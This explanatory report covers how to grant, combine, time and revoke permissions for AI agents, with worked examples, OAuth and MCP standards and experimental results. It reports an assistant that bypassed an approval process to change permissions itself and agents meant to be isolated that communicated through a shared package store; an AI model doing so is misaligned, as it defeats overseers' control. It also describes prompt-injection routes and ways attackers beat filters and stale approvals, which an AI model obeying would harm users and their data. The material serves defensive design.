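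Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the difficulty is now deciding which systems count as "sensitive". A public release page holds no secrets, yet an attacker could use a false release note there to tell thousands of customers to install a malicious program. Publishing a note is only a power to act under the narrow reading, but Ayzenberg's reading also makes the page a sensitive system, so an agent that can publish to it and reads strangers' issues already has all three properties.

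Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, or milder effects of injection such as false statements in an answer. The agent that nearly deleted somebody else's job on a shared cluster did so without an attacker's involvement. The rule also wouldn't have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted in a colleague's malicious set-up instructions, because that text came from the trusted user. Supervision can fail too, when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta has no ready answer for background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, and is researching whether other agents could supervise them. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

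Filters that try to catch malicious text are not yet reliable enough to replace these restrictions. Willison summarises an October 2025 test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules). By adapting their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Models have since become much harder to hijack, but persistent attackers still succeed too often for an agent that anybody on the internet can write to. Meta offers the rule only until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, which they can't yet do.

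### A general check

The Rule of Two sorts every permission into the same three categories. A team may also need to prevent outcomes that these categories don't cover, such as one agent both creating a supplier and paying its invoice. The general method is to list the forbidden outcomes, record what each action makes possible, and calculate whether a set of permissions could lead to any of those outcomes.

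*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this. Each node is a capability, either a permission the agent starts with or something that follows from those permissions. A rule connects a set of preconditions to a set of results, and it applies only when every precondition is present. The structure is a directed hypergraph, in which one connection can join more than two nodes.

Spera's worked example is a trip to Paris, but the method applies equally well to the release task. Suppose that only team members can write to the private repository and that the GPU machines have no internet connection. Three rules then describe the leak:

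| Rule | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to read the public issues | A stranger's instructions in the context |
| 2 | Permission to read the private repository | Private code in the context |
| 3 | A stranger's instructions, private code, and permission to publish | Private code in public (forbidden) |

The *closure* of a set of permissions is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. For the full grant, the calculation goes like this:

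1. Start with the four permissions.
2. Rules 1 and 2 have what they need, so add a stranger's instructions and private code.
3. Rule 3 now has all three preconditions, so add private code in public.
4. No rule adds anything more, so stop.

The closure contains a forbidden outcome, so the grant is unsafe. Without permission to publish, the calculation stops after step 2, and the remaining three permissions pass the check. In notation, C₀ is the starting set, and each later set Cᵢ₊₁ is Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose preconditions all lie in Cᵢ. If cl(A) is the closure of A and F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

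A computer can do this quickly. It keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions and lowers the count whenever one is met. When the count reaches zero, the rule fires. The work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in any rule.

Permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. To prove this, let u and v be capabilities, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u and v together produce f. Neither u nor v alone can produce f, so {u} and {v} are both safe, but {u, v} is unsafe. Checking every pair of permissions isn't enough either. In the release task, every pair passes under the three rules above, and only the combination of issues, repository and publishing fails.

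Removing a permission can never make a rule fire, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. A team therefore only needs to list the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are the unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. A grant is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them. The release task has one minimal unsafe set, made up of issues, repository and publishing. The four permissions have 16 possible subsets, counting the empty one. Two are unsafe, namely that set alone and that set with the GPUs, and the other 14 are safe.

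The Rule of Two gives the same 14 if publishing counts only as a power to act. Reading the issues brings untrusted input, reading the repository brings sensitive access, and the offline GPUs add none of the three. But the count changes with the assumptions:

| What the team assumes | Minimal unsafe sets | Subsets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only a leak through the release note matters | Issues + repository + publishing | 14 |
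| A false release note is also forbidden | Issues + publishing | 12 |
| Code can also leak through the GPU machines | Issues + repository + publishing; issues + repository + GPUs | 13 |
| Both of these additions apply | Issues + publishing; issues + repository + GPUs | 11 |

The second row applies Willison's objection. Once a false note counts as harm, the agent can be dangerous without having read anything private. Ayzenberg's broad reading of "sensitive" also gives 12.

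Keeping a complete list of minimal unsafe sets can become impractical. If a forbidden outcome has 20 preconditions and the agent can obtain each of them with either of two permissions, 40 permissions produce more than a million minimal unsafe sets. But a team can check one proposed grant without the list, using a single closure calculation.

### How much the proof adds

Spera acknowledges that none of this mathematics is new. Logicians described the same calculation in 1976 as a way to draw conclusions from "if all of these, then that" statements, and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera claims that setting out the mathematics for AI agents gives teams something they can use.

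Spera also argues that ordinary graphs, where each arrow runs from one capability to one other, can't represent the problem. This is true only if every node has to be a real capability of the system. As Spera concedes, a designer can add an artificial node meaning "has both u and v", activate it only when both are present, and draw an arrow from it to f. So security tools can still use graphs, but a review in any notation is unreliable if it considers permissions one at a time and then assumes the combination is safe.

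Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, traces the question of whether a user could acquire a right through a series of permitted steps to work by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman in the 1970s. The question is hard to decide in general. Spera's version is fast to calculate partly because it assumes a finite list of capabilities and rules, fixed in advance. An agent that can create accounts or install tools may gain capabilities that aren't on the list. The model also assumes that capabilities never expire, which suits information the agent has read but overstates the danger of a permission that someone has actually revoked.

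The larger weakness is that people have to write the list of rules. In the release task, a team that doesn't know its GPU machines can reach the internet will leave out the rule for that leak, and the calculation will approve a grant that it should reject. A thorough team may instead forbid most useful work, because a rule records that a leak is possible but not how likely it is. A finer method is to track where each value came from and where it may go.

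Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had a joint dependency, meaning that at least one step needed several capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% on ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% on TaskBench, whose makers had already labelled them. Two people checked a tenth of the records and largely agreed. Spera had not yet finished a planned replication on two further benchmarks. The figure counts dependencies in legitimate work, not dangerous tasks, but it suggests that a model of permissions without joint rules would misdescribe a large share of what agents do.

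### Splitting the release task

The full grant fails, but the team still wants its release note. It can divide the work between two sessions, the second of which starts with an empty context:

| Session | Permissions | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Issues, repository, GPUs | Untrusted input, sensitive access |
| Publishing | Publish the release note | Power to act |

Each session passes the check on its own, but that is little evidence that the two are safe together. If the drafting agent writes a note and the publishing agent posts it, an attacker can use a malicious issue to get the drafting agent to copy private code into the note or include instructions for the publishing agent. The shared note joins the two sets of permissions again, and the closure of their union contains the leak. Preventing it requires checking what passes between the sessions.

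Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* suggests a good way to do this. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a policy that code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, and Meta's rule borrows from it. The policy recommends having a process with few privileges handle the untrustworthy input, so that the more privileged process receives only objects in a simple, well-defined format.

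For the release task, the drafting session could pass on a version number, the numbers of the issues the release fixes, and a category for each fix from a fixed list, such as "crash" or "display error". An ordinary program would reject anything else. The publishing session would build the note from those fields without opening the issues, since reading them would expose it to the untrusted input. The test result should come straight from the test machines, because a hijacked drafting agent could falsely report a pass.

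Even a strict format can let a little information through. If the drafting agent may choose any 10 issues out of 100, its choice can encode about 44 bits, enough for a five-character password but not a code base. The team can prevent this by having the program, rather than the agent, look up which issues the release fixed. The categories can also carry a few bits, so a very cautious team would have the program assign those too.

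The drawback is a dull release note. If the team wants readable paragraphs, free text has to pass between the sessions, and a person should read it first. Meta asks for this supervision, and it works better here than it did in Claude Desktop because the reviewer sees one finished text just before it would become public. The reviewer still has to recognise private information, which is easy with a pasted block of code and harder with a sentence that reveals an unannounced feature.

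### When several agents hold the pieces

The same problem arises with two agents instead of two sessions. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. This treats the agents as if they shared everything. That's about right for a drafting agent and a publishing agent that exchange files freely, but it is useless for a company with a thousand agents, because some combination of their permissions will almost certainly be dangerous. The company needs to know which agents can affect one another.

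Parisel checks what the permissions can do together before any agent runs, using only the permissions themselves. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when one agent only delegates work to the other, because the reply can carry an injection back.

Each meeting gets a score, because some matter more than others. The company's systems form a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then teams. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and the whole company has depth 0. The distance is 1/2 if the smallest shared unit is the whole company, 1/8 if it is a division, and 1/32 if it is a team. A resource's distance to itself is zero. Parisel multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2, based on how sensitive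 the resources are. Each level of the tree changes the distance fourfold, so sensitivity never outweighs a difference in level.

If one agent writes what another reads, their score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If the agents exchange messages, the score covers all their actions. The company sets a threshold and draws an arrow between two agents when their score reaches it. An agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. Parisel searches this graph for dangerous combinations, such as an agent without access to sensitive data that can influence another agent's decision to grant access. An arrow means that influence is possible under the current permissions, not that any data has moved.

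This scoring finds links between distant parts of a company but can miss the risk in the release task. Suppose the drafting agent can write only to a shared folder, and the publishing agent can read only that folder. The distance is zero, so any threshold above zero leaves out the arrow, even though the private code would take this route. Parisel intends this and leaves such local exchanges to ordinary access controls. A company could instead set the threshold to zero, which keeps every arrow, and run Spera's closure calculation on each group of connected agents. This would produce more false alarms but catch the route through the shared folder.

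Either method depends on knowing how agents can communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared package store and acted jointly. A company's map of its agents therefore has to include the caches, package stores and log folders they share, as well as the channels intended for messages.

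## Granting everything, a part, or one step at a time

After a set of permissions passes the combination check, the approver still has to decide how much of it to grant and when. The approver can grant all of the set or none of it, grant only part of it, or grant permissions one step at a time. No option is best for every task. The choice depends mostly on whether the permissions are useful without one another and whether anyone can undo what the agent does with them.

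### One decision on the whole set

An approver who decides on all the permissions at once can see how they combine. In the release task, permission to publish a note looks harmless if the agent requests it alone at the end of a day's work, but it is easier to recognise as a way to leak code on a list that also includes access to strangers' issues and a private repository. The approver is also interrupted only once, and the agent doesn't start work it lacks the permissions to finish, which matters most when half-finished work does damage. For example, if an agent renames a data field that two services share but may change only one of them, the services can no longer exchange data, and the team is worse off than if the agent had never started.

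When permissions are granted all together, an approver who objects to one has to refuse them all or give in. *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* describes this problem on Cloudflare's own consent screen. An application could request only some of its scopes, but the user then had to approve or deny the request as it stood. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers made this harder to justify, because a server might request broad access just because an agent could in theory use all of it. Cloudflare now lets users narrow the request themselves. MCP security guidance also warns that users decline consent dialogs that list excessive scopes.

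### What a partial grant leaves behind

Partial allocation looks like an obvious improvement, since the agent gets something where it would otherwise get nothing. But for a joint need, that something is useless. Suppose a task needs four permissions and fails without any one of them. Four teams own the resources, and each team independently says yes with probability 0.95. The agent gets all four with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815, so the task can finish in 81.5% of cases under either rule. The rules differ in what the agent holds in the other 18.5%:

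| Teams that say yes | Share of cases | Held under all-or-nothing | Held under partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.45% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 17.15% | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.35% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 or 0 |

Under partial allocation, the teams grant an average of 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 permissions per task. Successful tasks account for 4 × 0.8145 = 3.258 of these. The remaining 0.542 belong to failed tasks, so each failed task has an average of 0.542 ÷ 0.1855 = 2.9 permissions it can't use. Unless someone releases them, a thousand attempted tasks leave about 540 permissions that serve no task and increase the damage a hijacked agent could do.

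If the agent instead asks the teams one after another and stops at the first refusal, it still finishes 81.5% of tasks, and it holds only 1.4 permissions on average when a task fails. However, it may have done a lot of work before the refusal, which comes at the fourth request in 23% of failures.

The 81.5% figure depends on the teams deciding independently. If one person makes all four decisions based only on whether they trust the agent, the four permissions are granted or refused together, so 95% of tasks can finish and partial allocation leaves no permission unused. If no task is ever refused by more than one team, only 80% can finish, and the agent holds three permissions it can't use on every failed task.

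### When partial allocation does better

Partial allocation produces more when each permission is useful on its own. If an agent is writing four regional sales summaries, each from a different database, with the same 95% chance of access to each, partial allocation lets it write 3.8 summaries on average and leaves it with none in one task in 160,000. With all-or-nothing allocation, it writes 3.26 on average and none in 18.5% of tasks. The difference of 0.54 summaries per task comes from permissions that were useless when the agent needed all four together.

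An alternative plan can also favour partial allocation. Suppose the release agent needs the issues, the repository and permission to publish, plus either the team's GPUs or an account with an outside testing service. Each of the five has a 95% chance of approval:

| Request | Chance that the task can finish |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, without the outside service | 81.5% |
| All-or-nothing, with all five permissions | 77.4% |
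| Partial, with all five permissions | 85.5% |

Adding the fallback to an all-or-nothing request makes success less likely, because somebody could refuse the fallback too. Partial allocation lets the agent use the fallback, but in about 90% of cases it grants both the GPUs and the outside service when the agent needs only one. The approver can avoid this by considering two complete packages, one with the GPUs and one with the outside service, and granting only one that is acceptable. The chance of success is also 85.5%, and the agent never holds both.

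### One step at a time

Stepwise allocation mainly helps by shortening the time the agent holds each permission. Suppose the release agent spends an hour on the issues, an hour on the code, six hours on the tests and six minutes on publishing. A stepwise grant lets it publish only during those six minutes, whereas an all-or-nothing grant lets it publish throughout the 8.1 hours, including the hour in which it reads strangers' bug reports.

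Under the all-or-nothing grant, the time the agent holds each permission, summed across permissions, is 32.4 permission-hours. Stepwise allocation reduces this to 21.4 if the agent keeps each permission until the end, and to 8.1 if it loses each one after use. More than half of the reduction therefore comes from revoking permissions, which people tend to forget. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against adding permissions after access errors without investigating the errors, because nobody revokes the added permissions and they accumulate. It recommends temporary access that ends automatically when the operation does.

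A series of narrow choices can also add up to a broader grant than necessary. For example, one scope might allow reading issues and editing their labels, while another allows reading issues, reading code and downloading old releases. An agent that needs only the issues at first picks the narrower scope. When it later needs the code, it has to add the other scope, and it can still edit labels even though it doesn't need to. It would have had less access in total if it had picked the broader scope at the start.

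This seems to be rare on Google's services. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* tested it on 23,448 synthetic workflows of two to eight API methods each. A program that took the narrowest option at each step finished with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. A program that took the widest minimal option at each step exceeded the whole-workflow minimum in 5.5% of cases. But each workflow used only one of 397 Google APIs, whereas the release task needs a code host, a compute cluster and a release page. Microsoft's tables lack the structure for the same test, and Xu regards the result as describing Google's scopes, not stepwise allocation in general.

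The experiment also measured only reach and did not test whether the permissions are dangerous together. When permissions for a release task are granted one step at a time, each request is small and fits the current step, but the last one, for permission to publish, completes the combination that can leak the code. An approver therefore has to judge each request together with every permission the session has held, including expired ones.

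One way to do this is to set a ceiling in advance. AWS recommends a *permission boundary*, which limits what an agent's role can do even if someone adds more permissions to the role later. If the ceiling passes the combination check, every subset of it passes too, so the agent can't assemble a combination that the check forbids through any sequence of requests within the ceiling. In the release task, a ceiling with all four permissions would fail the check, so publishing belongs in a separate session.

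Granting access one step at a time also takes longer. If an approver needs 20 minutes to answer each request, four requests in sequence can take 80 minutes, compared with 20 for a single request covering all four. A request that arrives at two in the morning may wait until the office opens.

### Approval fatigue

More prompts also mean less attention for each one. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. It also described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The company did not report a sample size or how many of the approvals were mistakes.

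By itself, the 93% approval rate shows only that users seldom refuse. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, so users who approve 93% could even be too strict. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to show users a dangerous prompt and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though part of that difference may arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.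 Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did not perform worse as sessions got longer. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the new action. When an agent makes many related requests, there are more earlier approvals for such a check to misread.

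Users who tire of prompts also turn them off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. For 43% of users, the rule covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. In these cases, step-by-step approval has become a blanket grant that nobody reviewed as a whole.

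People seem to review plans more carefully than individual prompts. By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of individual prompts but rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, so security concerns don't explain the whole gap. The gap still suggests that an approver's limited attention is better used on one plan than on fifty commands.

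### What the standards allow

Current standards permit all three rules but handle joint needs poorly. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the latest draft of OAuth, dated 3 September, lets an authorization server ignore some or all of the scopes a client requests, because of its own policy or the user's instructions. If the server grants something different, it must tell the client what the token covers. But a scope request is a plain list in which each entry adds access, so a client can't mark two scopes as useless without each other. A client that needs both has to compare the scopes granted with those it requested, and give up the token if either is missing.

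The draft also allows stepwise access after a single approval. Once a user approves a set of scopes, the client may receive a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for access tokens with the same scopes or fewer. The user could approve the whole set once, and the host could then give the agent a token for only the current step. This lets the user see all the permissions together, while the agent holds each one only briefly. It works only if the agent can't reach the refresh token, because anyone who can use that token could obtain everything the user approved.

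Scopes are often too coarse for an approver to judge what an agent will do. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* defines a more detailed format that can describe, for example, a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. The authorization server must show the user the merged set of requirements, including any ordinary scopes, and the user can authorise less than the client requested. But if one entry has an unknown type or lacks a required field, the server must reject the entire request, so a single formatting mistake by an agent can deny it every permission it requested.

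A request in this format can also ask for more than intended, because every action listed in an entry applies to every location in it. If the release agent lists the actions "read" and "write" and the locations "repository" and "release page" in one entry, it requests all four combinations, including permission to change the code. It needs two entries, one for reading the repository and one for writing to the release page. There is also no standard way to compare two requests, so an authorization server needs separate rules for each type of resource to determine whether an agent's new request is broader than its last one.

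Google lets ordinary users approve some of the permissions an application requests without approving the rest. For example, if a script requests access to a user's spreadsheets and forms, a user who needs it only for spreadsheets can approve that part alone (Google, 2025). This is the simplest form of a separable need. If the user later runs a part of the script that lacks authorization, the script may ask again, and the log of failed runs links to a page where the user can grant the missing permissions (Google, 2025). According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, the checkboxes for choosing permissions appear only when an application requests at least two scopes, including at least one for something other than signing in. Developers have to make sure their code can handle a partial grant.

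The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes for discovery and reading, and requesting more when the agent first attempts a privileged operation. A server can accidentally undermine this. Under the MCP rules of 28 July 2026, if the server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If a developer publishes the full catalogue there, the client's first request will include every scope the server offers.

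For later requests, a server may name only the scopes the operation needs, or add others it expects the client to need soon. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a middle course of including related scopes that are commonly used together. This reduces prompts, but the guidance calls it a mistake to bundle unrelated privileges for that purpose. The server's developer has to decide which scopes count as related.

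The client then has to keep track of the scopes it already has. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from the software company WunderGraph, describes a client that replaced its old scopes with the new ones instead of adding to them. Each new token lacked a scope that the previous one had, and the company's system went into an endless loop. Under the current rules, the client should avoid this by combining the new scopes with those it requested before.

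But the scopes a client requested can differ from those the user granted. If a user unticks one scope at the first prompt, a client that follows the step-up procedure literally will ask for it again at the next, and a tired user may approve it. Elsewhere, the Model Context Protocol rules tell clients to include previously *granted* scopes, which would avoid the problem. Developers who want refusals to last should follow that version. The security guidance also advises clients to remember recent refusals.

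### Exploring first, then asking once

Staged authorisation builds on the limited exploration that Zhou and Zhang suggest for incomplete plans. It is a compromise between one large decision and many small ones. The agent first finds out what the task involves, then makes a single request for the remaining permissions it needs.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, works through an invented example. An employee called Emily has a customer review the next day and asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a usage dashboard:

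1. The agent searches a catalogue that lists only what Emily is allowed to discover. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose.
2. A policy check confirms that she may request viewing access.
3. The agent shows her the exact request, and she confirms it.
4. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit this request once. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.
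5. A designated approver decides, and a separate service grants the access using the recorded details, not the agent's description of them.

If the agent requests a different dashboard or a higher level of access, Emily has to confirm again. Vuppala bases the design on a real test in which an assistant was told that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. It had no instruction to bypass the approval process, but it skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions itself.

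In the release task, the agent could start with the public issues and a list of the repositories that the team lead can already see. If an issue turns out to concern a second private repository, the agent can request both repositories and the GPUs together. The team then decides once, on the access that the work actually needs. However, the agent has already read strangers' text by the time it writes the request, so an attacker could plant an issue to make an unrelated repository look relevant. The approver therefore has to compare the request with the original task rather than rely on the agent's explanation of why it needs more.

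Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, automate part of this. Their system hides a risky tool until the plan needs it and a trusted source has confirmed its use. For example, an email agent can't see the sending tool until there is a record that the recipient was confirmed. That record may come from a user's click or a verification tool, but never from text the agent has read.

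The system also favors safer plans. It scores each plan as its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and selects the plan with the lowest score. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. With the default λ of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the system selects a plan with several steps of searching and verifying over a shorter one that takes an irreversible action.

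On their own benchmark, Iyer and Suresh Babu found that across seven hosted models, the method eliminated injected calls to high-risk tools while they were hidden, and agents still completed tasks that required authorisation. The protection failed when the researchers let injected text forge the confirmation. The method rates each tool separately, so it can miss tools that are dangerous only in combination, and it would complement a check for such combinations rather than replace it.

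### Checking the whole plan or each change to it

An agent may revise its plan after the approver has accepted it. A system can check the whole plan before the agent starts, or check each change as the agent makes it. Checking the whole plan shows how the steps combine before any of them takes effect, but the result applies only to that plan. Checking each change lets the system assess revisions the agent makes as it learns, but the system can miss how the steps combine if it considers only the latest change.

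Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a small example of how this happens. An agent is investigating a failed software deployment. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and send customer traffic to the selected version. It must not send customers to an unreviewed version. Two sequences are possible:

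- *Safe*: select the version, record the review, send the traffic.
- *Unsafe*: select the version, send the traffic.

Both end with the same permitted action, so a check without memory has to produce the same result for each. It either blocks legitimate work or allows the violation. A check of the final state would detect the problem only after customers had reached the unreviewed software.

Zhu and Wang's system checks each change to the plan against the task the user originally approved. The approved task is a structured record of what the agent must achieve, which resources it may use, which states are forbidden and which sequences of actions are allowed. When the agent adds a subgoal, replaces one or delegates it to another agent, the system checks what has already happened and what could still happen under the new plan. In the unsafe sequence, the agent changes its goal to "production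 responds" and drops the review. The system rejects the new goal before the agent can redirect any traffic. If the system can't decide, it blocks the change. If the relevant policy or conditions have changed, it requires fresh authorisation.

The system allowed no forbidden outcome in 48 test cases where the plan drifted beyond the approved task, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. A simpler check that tracked only the sequence of actions blocked every forbidden sequence, but it let all the operations through in 11 cases where the problem was something else, such as a wider set of resources or outdated information. So an incremental check needs to track which accounts or files an action affects, as well as the order of the actions.

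These results apply to tasks that fit a fixed vocabulary of states and actions. Someone has to translate the user's request into that vocabulary and approve the translation, which Zhu and Wang do not try to automate. The effort may be worthwhile for a company that runs the same deployment procedure every week, but probably not for a one-off request to tidy up a shared drive.

Zhu and Wang name CaMeLoT as the closest whole-plan method. Before an agent acts, CaMeLoT converts its plan into a model of possible states and checks rules about the order of events. MiniScope's permission solver also starts from a complete plan, but it looks for the smallest grant of permissions rather than forbidden sequences. Such methods suit tasks whose steps the agent can predict. If the plan changes often, a whole-plan check has to run again after each change and account for what the agent has already done, which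 makes it work much like a good incremental check.

### Choosing a rule

The kind of need narrows the choice, and the approver then has to consider whether anyone can undo the effects and how much a delay would cost. All the rules in this table assume that the permissions have passed the combination check:

| Kind of need | Can someone undo the effects? | Cost of delay | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
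| Joint, all at the same moment | Yes or no | Low or high | All-or-nothing, with a final approval before any irreversible action if time allows |
| Joint, at different steps | Yes | Low or high | One decision on the whole set, then a narrow token for each step |
| Joint, at different steps | No | Low | One decision on the whole set, then a second approval just before the irreversible step |
| Joint, at different steps | No | High | One decision on the whole set, with conditions that a program checks before the irreversible step |
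| Separable | Yes | Low or high | Partial, starting with whatever the approver grants |
| Separable | No | Low or high | Partial for the reversible work, with a separate decision on the rest |
| Sequential, with useful results along the way | Yes | Low | Stepwise, below a ceiling |
| Sequential, with useful results along the way | Yes | High | One decision on the foreseeable steps, then narrow tokens |
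| Not yet known | Limit exploration to reversible actions | Low or high | Staged, with one request after exploration |

A single task can use several rows of the table. In the release task, the agent can begin a draft with access to either the issues or the repository, so partial allocation suits those two permissions. It should get all eight GPUs or none. Publishing needs its own decision because readers may act on a release note before anyone can withdraw it. That decision belongs in a separate session, when the tests have passed and a person can read the finished text. If the team can't wait for a person, a program can check that the tests passed and build the note from fixed fields.

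## Limiting how long permissions last and withdrawing them

A narrow grant turns into a broad one if nobody ends it. In the release task, the agent needs the private repository for about an hour. If nobody withdraws its token, the agent can still open the repository next month, while reading a stranger's bug report for some other purpose. A permission can end in four ways:

- *Expiry*: the permission is a *lease*, a grant that expires by itself after a set time.
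- *Release*: the agent gives the permission back when it has finished with it.
- *Closure*: the system withdraws the permission when an agreed event occurs, such as the tests passing.
- *Revocation*: a person or a monitoring program withdraws it early.

Expiry is the most dependable way to end a permission, because it works even if the agent is hijacked and no administrator is available, but choosing how long the permission should last is difficult. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. A service can check with the issuer at every use that a token is still valid, which slows each operation, or the issuer can hand out tokens that last about five minutes and refuse to renew them. The first version of *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has no revocation checks and relies on tokens that last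 less than an hour.

If an administrator discovers at a random moment that an agent has been hijacked, and can only refuse to renew its token, the agent keeps its access for half the token's lifetime on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for a five-minute token. But six hours of GPU tests would take 72 five-minute tokens instead of six one-hour tokens, and an outage at the issuer could interrupt the tests at any renewal.

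*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard message that a client can send to tell the authorization server it no longer needs a token. An agent can reduce its own access this way, but it has no reason to do so if it has been hijacked.

A system can withdraw a permission without the agent's cooperation. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, which gives a coding agent access to an extra file when its work reaches that file and removes the access when the tests pass. Portico relies only on trusted events, so the agent can't extend or close a grant by writing that a step is complete. Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent finished all ten tasks under both systems. When it later tried to reread the extra file, Portico refused every time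 and the other system allowed it every time.

That result mainly confirms that Portico works as designed. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. In 42 combinations of model and task on real software projects, agents finished all 42 without closure but only 31 with it. Some grants closed too early, some tasks had no trusted way to reopen a grant, and some agents didn't ask again.

Someone has to decide what should trigger revocation. Surapani and colleagues' list of triggers includes a cancelled task, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls and a detected injection. They also distinguish suspending an agent from retiring it, and both from deleting its record, which investigators may need later.

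### Approvals that outlive their context

Coding agents often store a user's answers to permission prompts, and these can last much longer than any token. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how the source code of eight coding agents handles an approval after the user gives it. Four of them (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) turn the approval into a rule that later tasks can reuse.

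When a user permanently approves an action, the agent often stores a rule that covers more than the user saw. If the user approves a command that changes the access settings of one file, Gemini CLI stores only the command's name and allows it on any file. Goose stores only the name of the tool, so approving one shell command approves them all. After a single ordinary task, Goose would have let through every later action that otherwise needed approval. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI would have let through 84% of such actions, Codex 12% and OpenCode 11%.

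Zhang and colleagues then tested whether old approvals help an attacker, using 508 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. For each case, they set a history of up to 64 harmless tasks without checking whether its approvals would help the attack. A program allowed an action only if the current task or an earlier approval covered it.

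With no history, no attack succeeded. With 64 earlier tasks and approvals that covered a whole type of operation, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% with GPT-4.1, 23.7% with Qwen3-14B and 11.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate was 0.4% with Llama 3.3 70B and zero with Claude Sonnet 5, both of which rarely attempted the harmful action. Attacks succeeded more often as the history grew because the stored approvals let more attempts through, not because the models attempted more harm.

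Narrower approvals helped a great deal. For the four models that were affected, the results after 64 tasks were:

| What an old approval covers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The same operation on anything | 11.4–35.1% |
| The same operation within the same scope, such as one email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| The same operation on exactly the same resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Nothing outside the task in which the user gave it | 0% |

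These figures probably overstate the benefit of asking again, because the experiment counted every new prompt as a refusal. With users like Anthropic's paid testers, who rarely refused even a clearly dangerous command, new prompts would have stopped far fewer attacks.

A second experiment tested the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases. The researchers first collected useful approvals through harmless tasks, then kept the approved command the same and changed something it depended on, such as the program it started or a software library it loaded. The stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the smallest increase against Codex. Even an approval for one exact command can become unsafe, because the command may do something different the next time it runs.

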